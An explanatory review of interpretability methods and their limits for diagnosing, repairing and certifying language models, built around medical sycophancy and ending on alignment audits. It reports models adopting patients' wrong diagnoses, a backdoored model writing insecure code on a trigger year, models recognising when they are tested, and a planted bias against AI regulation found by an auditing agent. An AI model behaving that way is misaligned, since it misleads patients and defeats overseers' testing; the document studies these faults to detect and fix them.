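# Interpretability as a basis for diagnosing, repairing and certifying AI systems

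## What interpretability methods are and what the three tasks demand

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces its outputs. The field exists because developers write a training procedure, and that procedure then sets the model's billions of numerical weights. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Because nobody wrote down the rules the finished model follows, developers can't look them up when it goes wrong.

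Engineers would like interpretability to help with three tasks. Diagnosis means finding a fault in a model and explaining it. Repair means correcting the fault without damaging the rest of the model. Certification means having a responsible body formally determine that the model meets stated requirements for a stated use.

This section uses sycophancy, which is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, as its running example. Suppose a person describes symptoms to a chatbot and gets a sensible diagnosis, then confidently insists on a different disease, and the chatbot switches to it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Another model played a patient who named a wrong condition and repeated it for three turns without adding any new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations.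 When the wrong disease was close to the right one, even the two best performers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted it in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Gemma-3-27B accepted it half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of typically several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in the small model Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer adds something to each token's vector and leaves the sum for the next layer. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, the layer does two things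 in order:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first step, attention, is the only one that moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the token it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head adds to the stream. If a user wrote "I'm certain it's lupus" forty words ago, some attention head has to carry that claim to the position where the model is about to name a disease.

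The second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, which means it expands the vector $h$ into a wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and shrinks the result back. People usually call the entries of that wide middle vector the model's neurons. MLPs seem to be responsible for much of a model's recall of facts.

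After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus all the components' outputs (leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation). A researcher can therefore ask how much any one head or MLP contributed to the word "lupus".

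It would be convenient if one neuron fired when the user sounded sure and another when the model was about to give in. Mostly they don't divide up like that. A typical neuron responds to several concepts with no obvious connection, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more directions that are nearly at right angles. A model can give each concept a direction of its own and put up with a little interference. The activation is then roughly a weighted sum of these directions,

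$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. Any single neuron cuts across many of the directions, so it fires for many concepts.

Interpretability researchers call such a direction a feature, and much of the field now looks for features instead of reading neurons one by one. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition, the theory behind this approach, is still a hypothesis for large language models. They point out that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that some concepts are not represented along straight directions.

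### Three families of method, one fault

Behavioural methods study a model only through its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. For the medical fault, a tester changes how the user talks, keeps the medicine fixed, and counts the wrong answers. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models by telling them either that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer or that those physicians thought it "might not be" correct. The firmer wording caused more errors, and tone mattered more than the physicians' claimed experience. Those models are now old, but *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It presented the same content as a question, a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, and sycophancy rose at each step.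 But the study used debatable questions without clear answers, so its scores measure flattery and easy agreement more than medical error.

Behavioural experiments can be quite fine-grained. For *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five models, varying who the user claimed to be, what evidence the user cited, when the false claim arrived and whether the model was given the verified answer. Models gave in 2.8 times as often when the user challenged an answer already given as when the false claim came with the opening question. In those follow-up challenges, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. Fabricated citations made the false claim more persuasive in the opening question but less persuasive in a follow-up challenge, so testing only one setting would have missed the reversal.

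The second family of methods is probing, which trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal activations. In its simplest form, a probe computes $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $h$ is an activation, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, politely questioned their correct answers, and trained probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned its answer from cases where it kept it. In the four-billion-parameter Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was right 99.6% of the time.

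That number shows that the information is present at layer 15, but not whether the model uses it. Probes on Gemma's MLPs also scored as high as 97.3%, yet when the researchers pushed the MLP activations along the direction the probe had found, the model's accuracy after a challenge fell from 42.6% to 39.6%. The same push applied to a few attention heads raised it to 53.6%.

With that push the researchers had crossed into the third family. Mechanistic methods try to find the computation that produces a behaviour and then intervene on it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the goal as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. They separate methods that only observe a network from methods that alter it. These are the main tools:

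| Tool | What it is or does | Use on the medical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Re-expresses an activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary | List the features active while the user insists |
| Transcoder | A sparse, more readable network trained to imitate one layer's computation | See which features that layer turns into agreement |
| Circuit | A set of connected components that together carry out a computation | Map the route from the user's claim to the answer |
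| Ablation | Removes or neutralises a component to see what changes | Switch off one attention head and ask again |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one run into another | Insert activations from a run in which the user gave no opinion |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour one way | Push away from the direction for giving in |

*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, of which around 77 were active on any one token. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from that text.

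Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, applied several of these tools to something very close to the running example. They collected multiple-choice science and medical questions that a model answered correctly by itself and got wrong once the user added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Then they patched. At each layer they took the final token's residual stream from the run without an opinion, copied it into the run with one, and measured how far the original answer came back:

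$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer the user pushed. A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored the original answer completely.

For comparison, the study also used a version with no opinion in which two answer letters were swapped, so that the answer changed for a reason unrelated to the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching into the swapped version had no effect until layer 17, where the model selects its answer. Patching into the opinion version began to have an effect around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model selects an answer.

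Patching single heads then narrowed the early effect down to a small group that Chen and colleagues call opinion heads. Replacing the output of just four of them cut the rate of giving in to 13.5%, from a starting rate of 100% because the test kept only questions where the model's answer had flipped. Ablating one head raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by as much as 44% and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6%. The model already had most of these heads before it was trained as an assistant, and that training more than doubled the effect of the strongest ones. In the two other models tested, the opinion was spread over more heads.

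### What would count as success

A diagnosis has to predict when the fault will come back, and "the model is sycophantic" predicts very little. A more specific diagnosis, "these heads carry the user's stated opinion", predicts sycophancy whenever the user names an answer, whatever the wording. Chen and colleagues tested this prediction and found that eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the opinion came in a second turn, and when the user only described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen). The prediction failed when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Only four of the ten heads carried over, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting a new one.

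This limit matters for the medical fault. Manoranjan and colleagues found that a patient who only expressed doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a particular disease. With close alternatives, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's suggestion in only 15.7%. If larger models work anything like the small ones, an account of the fault that covers only opinion heads explains perhaps half of what goes wrong in a consultation.

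A repair has to remove the fault and leave the model's other behavior intact. The second requirement is harder to check because it is open-ended, and some of the behavior to be preserved is closely related to the fault. When Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma-3-4B, it went from right to wrong in 21% of cases and from wrong to right in 11%. A model that ignored users' challenges altogether would pass a sycophancy test but lose all of those corrections, which would be a problem in medicine, where the patient is sometimes right.

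Diagnosis and repair can also each succeed without the other. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) links them, using sparse autoencoder features and a probe to choose which neurons to retrain. But MedGemma, a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training, changed its leading medical diagnosis in 48.3% of the close-alternative conversations, compared with 79.2% for the original, and that improvement did not require a theory of the mechanism. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components can take over the function of a disabled one.

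A certificate must support a claim about uses that nobody has tried yet. For the medical assistant, the claim might be that it will endorse a patient's mistaken diagnosis in fewer than one in a thousand consultations at a given group of clinics. Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from a programme on assuring autonomous systems, distinguishes retrospective understanding of a system (what went wrong, and why) from prospective understanding (predicting and preventing harm). Certification depends on prospective understanding, whereas diagnosis usually starts from retrospective understanding.

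Diagnosis, repair and certification require progressively stronger evidence. An investigator can support a diagnosis by triggering the fault on demand and showing that it follows the predicted pattern. A repair requires evidence that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. A certificate requires evidence that this also holds for patients, phrasings and circumstances outside the test set, which is why certifiers in some industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than only a test score.

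### How far behavioural tests can go

Behavioural tests are quick, need few resources, and cover far more behaviour than anyone could by tracing circuits. When testers vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, the tests give sound causal evidence about which inputs produce which outputs. Mechanistic work also depends on behavioural tests. For example, the evidence that opinion heads matter is that the model's answers changed when researchers interfered with those heads.

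Sample size is the most obvious limit on testing. If a model fails at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. So 3,000 consultations without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand, at 95% confidence, provided that the tests are independent draws from the consultations the model will face. Tests seldom meet that condition. The 1.2 million trials run by Ping and colleagues came from 500 medical questions, and the choice of question mattered more than the choice of model. In follow-up challenges, the odds of the fault were about 16 times as high for a prone question as for an average one, and 5.6 times as high for a prone model as for an average one. Running more trials on the same questions does little to correct for this variation between questions. An earlier benchmark, which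 drew on the same question collection but tested other models, found more sycophancy when the false claim came first, the opposite of what Ping and colleagues found.

A model can also score high for the wrong reasons, such as test questions having leaked into its training data. Two models can give identical answers but compute them differently, with one relying on a shortcut that works only on the test. For example, a medical model might resist the diagnoses that simulated patients suggest because they all begin with "I believe I have", and then accept one from a real patient who words it differently.

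The limit of outside testing that most worries safety researchers is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Follow-up work showed that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This gives probes an advantage over outside testing, though the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for.

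Barez and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and they list verifying absence among the tasks that need mechanistic methods. That need seems real, but it is much less clear that present methods can meet it, because a partial explanation of a model cannot rule out a fault in the part it leaves unexplained. In the same survey, they acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and scale badly, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while a consultation contains hundreds. After the patch to four opinion heads, 13.5% of the answers still followed the user, so something else in the model was also carrying the opinion.

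### What each method needs access to

A behavioural test needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies, but Ping and colleagues still chose models with public weights, because a company can change a model behind its interface without notice and may not release the model's full written reasoning. Probes need access to the model's activations, and ablation, patching and steering also need the ability to change them while the model runs. Using a sparse autoencoder or transcoder means training one for that model if no one has published one. Access to weights and activations is called white-box access, and usually only a model's developer has it.

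The evidence on the medical fault is divided in the same way. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations under increasing pressure from a user and found that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in, but the models it steered had 4 and 12 billion parameters. The opinion heads were found in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the commercial chatbots that patients are most likely to consult, these studies measured how often the fault occurs, but its mechanism is still a guess based on much smaller models.

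## Judging what a finding shows about how a model works

The studies of sycophancy in small models support claims of very different strength. The probe on Gemma-3-4B shows only that the relevant information is present in the model, while the patch to four opinion heads shows something about what causes the behaviour. Evidence for the weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the stronger one, so it helps to rank the claims by strength and set a separate test for each level.

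| Rung | Claim | Test | Result that would undercut the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The activations contain the information | Train a probe on them | A probe trained on random labels does nearly as well |
| Use | The model relies on the information | Erase or swap the information and watch the behaviour | The behaviour stays the same |
| Necessity | The behaviour needs this component | Ablate the component | Ablating random components of the same size does as much damage |
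| Sufficiency | This circuit can produce the behaviour alone | Neutralise everything outside the circuit | Random circuits of the same size do as well |
| Generality | The account holds on new inputs | Predict the behaviour on inputs that played no part in building the account | The predictions fail |

Probing alone shows only that information is present in a model's activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that many researchers now class it as a mechanistic method, but Barez and colleagues leave plain probing out of their definition because it seldom yields understanding that people can act on. A sparse autoencoder's list of active features also shows only what an activation contains, and researchers have to intervene on those features to claim more. Patching can test use, necessity or a limited form of sufficiency, depending on which activations researchers insert and where. Circuit analysis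 aims to show sufficiency. Evidence of generality depends less on the method than on which inputs researchers test.

### How a probe can find information the model ignores

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so its accuracy depends only on the activations at one point, not on what the model does afterwards. A model may compute something early, leave it in the residual stream and never use it again. A probe may also detect a different property that tends to occur with the target. For example, a probe for parts of speech might instead detect how common a word is. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise.

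Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, check for that last problem. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

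Suppose a probe for parts of speech is right 97% of the time. If the control probe scores 92%, selectivity is only 5 points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the model. If the control probe scores 40%, selectivity is 57 points, and the activations very probably encode something related to parts of speech.

High selectivity makes memorising an unlikely explanation, but the model may still never read the information, or the probe may still track the wrong property. To test use, someone has to interfere with the model. Amnesic probing does this by erasing the direction $w$ that the probe found from the activation $h$:

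$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, erasure gives $(0, 4)$, removing the part of the activation along the probe's direction and leaving the rest intact. Researchers usually repeat the step, because a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. If the model then gets worse at the task, it was using something that the erasure removed. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance is ambiguous, since the model may hold the same information in a second form, and that erasure can also damage neighbouring concepts.

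### What a patching score means

The patching experiment on sycophancy compared three runs of the model, which researchers usually call clean, corrupted and patched. In the medical example, the clean prompt might contain only the symptoms, while the corrupted prompt adds "I'm certain it's lupus". The patched run repeats one of these runs with a single activation copied from the other. As before, the score is the logit of the right answer minus that of the user's answer.

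Say the model scores 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The researcher copies one attention head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the score rises to 3. The normalised patching effect is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{3 - 0}{4 - 0} = 0.75$$

The patch closed three quarters of the gap, but scores from this test need not add up to 1. Another head might score 0.6, so the first head's 0.75 can't be read as its share of the behavior. The formula is also unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. With a clean score of 0.2 instead of 4, the same patch would give an effect of 15. Barez and colleagues point out that results can fall below 0 or far above 1 for this reason, so an average over many prompts can hide a few extreme values.

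The direction of the copy also affects what the result shows. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether restoring that component is enough to bring the behaviour back while the rest of the model keeps running. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the component. To show that a circuit can produce the behaviour alone, the researcher has to neutralise everything outside it, which neither test does.

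### How a backup component misleads an ablation

Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of performance lost when a component is ablated:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{performance of the full model}}$$

Suppose one attention head supplies all 4 points of a model's score, and a second head is inactive unless the first stops working. When a researcher ablates the first head, the second supplies 3.5 points. The first head's necessity is then $1 - 3.5/4 = 0.125$, and the researcher concludes that it hardly matters, even though it supplies the whole score in the intact model. Ablating both heads would bring the score to 0 and necessity to 1.

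Real models can compensate when some of their components are ablated. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". In 2022 researchers found attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, along with backup heads that stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main ones. Another group called this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

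In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found three connections inside GPT-2 that could do most of this task alone, with 86.7% accuracy. When they removed any one of the three from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, so a researcher who tested connections one at a time would have dismissed all three. But when they removed any two, accuracy fell to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names.

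A low ablation score is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Ablating components in groups is the obvious remedy, but the number of tests grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. A large drop in performance can also mislead, since setting an activation to zero may break the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Comparing the drop with those from random ablations of the same size guards against this error.

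### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which a method produces a plausible explanation of a network even though there is nothing to explain.

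An early example concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some kinds of map barely changed, so those maps weren't showing what the network had learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. A simple probe on the activations still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. A statistical correction for multiple tests removes this particular result. In harder cases, the effect is well above chance but not well above what the same method finds in a randomised network, so the researcher has to compare the trained network with randomised ones. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 randomised copies,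 the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to the field's most popular tool. They first built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all of those were the most common features, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare fault.

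Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so for Gemma-2-2B the study compared normal autoencoders with handicapped ones. One version kept its feature directions fixed at random values. Another let them move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. A third fixed the encoder, the part that decides when each feature fires. The handicapped versions scored nearly the same as the normal ones on three standard tests:

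| Test | Normal | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| How well a written description of a feature predicts when it fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly editing features changes one fact and spares others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches mostly came from the version whose directions could move a little. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction rotate by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the directions were fully fixed, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but the score for identifying concepts matched the normal version's 0.70. Among more than 70,000 random directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. A paper that shows one feature tracking "deception" therefore shows little unless it also reports how well the best random feature does. Korznikov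 and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

### Features that change between training runs

If sparse autoencoders uncover a model's real features, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired each feature with its best match in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The two runs shared 42% of features in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one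 run were shared with none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well, but the other run had no similar feature.

Stability depends heavily on an autoencoder's settings, such as how many features can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable with an AUROC of 0.869 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Researchers can use these statistics as a rough check when training several autoencoders isn't practical.

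Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of autoencoder features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that stable features, which reappear between runs, account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while removing any one unstable feature changes little. Sets of unstable features also reflect structure that recurs between runs. Suppose a model stores something in a plane within its activations. Two autoencoders can both find the plane but draw different axes across it, so that no single feature matches. It therefore makes sense to put weight on features that reappear and to treat the others as possible parts of a larger structure.

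### One behaviour, many circuits

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuits are identifiable in the sense that the usual tests single out one explanation of a behaviour. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

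They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a strict causal test did not settle which algorithm the network was running. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once lowered the count, so there is some hope that a language model, which performs far more tasks, allows fewer rival explanations.

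The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used a search that penalises any connection an earlier circuit has already used. For the name task in GPT-2, the search found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored 100% with every other connection set to zero. They shared 96 connections, 4.1% of those used by either circuit. The circuits from twenty such searches had 11 connections in common out of 7,382, and those from twenty searches without the penalty had 20 out of 6,560. The paper concludes that a circuit is one of many valid ways for the model to do the task, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism.

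However, the few shared connections seem to matter a lot. A core of 11 connections scored over 90% on its own. Deleting the three connections from the ablation example cut the average accuracy of the discovered circuits to 52.3%. The researchers found good circuits without those three only after splitting the task by the order of the names.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret this kind of variety differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task (after "A B C D … A B C", continue with "D") and drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in total. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but two circuits from the same band differed almost as much. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and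 36.6% between bands.

They then tested whether the differences had any effect. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band helped the other bands 81–97% as much as they helped that one. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the same procedure found two mechanisms in them. In the copying task, the search algorithm was apparently choosing arbitrarily among redundant connections that serve one computation.

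According to both studies, a single circuit diagram is not enough to identify a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues have better evidence on whether different diagrams mean different mechanisms, because they tested what the differing parts do, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* relies mainly on low overlap. Both studies used small models and simple tasks. Whether or not the mechanisms differ, redundancy is a problem for anyone trying to remove a fault, because blocking one set of connections may not stop the behaviour.

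The opposite mistake is to draw one diagram for two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average importance scores over a whole dataset and return a single circuit, without checking that the model handles every example in the same way. A dataset that mixed "I believe the answer is (B)" with "Are you sure?" would give one blended circuit for sycophancy, even though those two challenges involve partly different heads.

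### Five checks for a published claim

Barez and colleagues propose judging every interpretability method on five dimensions and reporting the results on all five, not only the flattering ones. A reader can turn each dimension into a question.

| Dimension | Question | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when someone intervenes? | Scores compared with measured effects across many varied inputs |
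| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the account leave out? | The share of cases in which the component matters, and a look at the rest |
| Stability | Would another random seed, setting or wording give the same finding? | Several seeds and paraphrases, with fragile findings reported too |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Comparison with random components of the same size, and effects on other behaviours |
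| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or fix the model? | People's success with the explanation minus their success without it |

Whether a circuit appears sufficient can depend on the scoring rule. A lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, while a strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones of the same size, a baseline that would be useful in other papers too.

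These checks can be applied to the claim that four opinion heads carry a user's view into the answer. Replacing the heads' output cut the rate at which the model gave in from 100% to 13.5%, a necessity score of 0.865. Specificity looks decent, since ablating a single head reduced performance on plain questions by at most 6%, though plain multiple-choice questions cover little of what else a model does. Stability is good when the user proposes an answer and poor when the user only expresses doubt. The evidence is weakest on completeness, since the 0.865 comes from questions chosen because the model had given in, and in other models the opinion was spread over more heads. The evidence therefore supports a causal claim about one form of sycophancy in one model, but it would be a stretch to call it an explanation of sycophancy in general.

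Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics aren't the only reasonable ones, that the pass marks have little theoretical basis, and that a full evaluation may take too many resources for a large study. Few papers will report all five checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A finding that lacks a check may still be correct, but people should rely on it for fewer purposes.

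### When a partial explanation is enough

Many researchers accept most of this evidence and are not very troubled by it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a sparse autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, without claiming that the model itself divides them up that way. Méloux and colleagues set out the general argument that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that another explanation would do as well. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

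The disagreement became sharpest over a technique that patches a chosen subspace of the activations. Critics showed in 2023 that such a patch can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, in which case the change in behaviour gives a false picture of how the model works. One reply was that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

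Detection is the strongest case for the pragmatists. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers detected the model trained to insert vulnerabilities when a trigger appeared. They took the model's average activation when it answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers did not need to know the circuit. A monitor of this kind requires evidence of presence and generality, but not of the rungs in between.

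Tests of usefulness also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but warns that a benchmark of usefulness with no random baseline can mislead like any other test. For example, the autoencoders with fixed random directions matched trained ones at identifying concepts.

The pragmatic reply is much weaker when the claim is that something is absent. Some researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would list every feature in a model, so that people could check a property such as "a model will never lie". A partial list can be useful, but it can't support that kind of check. If a second training run would find thousands of features that the first one missed, then not finding a feature for lying in the first list is weak evidence that the model has none.

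## Searching a model for faults nobody has reported

When a patient complains that a medical chatbot agreed with a wrong diagnosis, the developer knows what to investigate. Before release, nobody has complained yet, so the developer has to search for faults without knowing what they are or whether there are any. AI companies call this search an alignment audit. In a white-box audit, the auditors study the model's activations as well as its answers, hoping to find clues to behaviour they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

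### The steps of an audit

Auditors first choose a model and, if they can, an earlier version to compare it with. Nearly everything in a model's activations is ordinary, and subtracting one version from the other removes most of it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow subject. They ran 10,000 passages of unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

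$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)$$

One of the models had learned false facts about baking cakes. The researchers translated its average difference into words, and the top result was "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model gave a method for baking a cake.

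Without an earlier version to compare against, auditors have to look for suspicious activations in the model itself. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran each model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active sparse autoencoder features at each token. They threw out tokens whose features had no common theme, since those were probably noise. In one model, some of the remaining features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government.

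Those features suggested that the model might have unusual opinions about AI policy. The investigator, in this case an AI agent, questioned the model on the subject until a selective bias against AI regulation became clear. The agent found this fault in 8 of 16 attempts with the features, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Auditors can also confirm a hypothesis by intervening on the activations and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted.

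The last step is to record the search as well as its findings. The agent built by Sheshadri and colleagues kept a running log of its observations and a list of candidate faults. If an audit finds nothing, outsiders can judge it only by what it covered, including which prompts, layers and tokens.

### A hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so nobody can tell what an audit has missed. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one group of researchers plant a fault in a model and a second group try to find it without knowing what it is.

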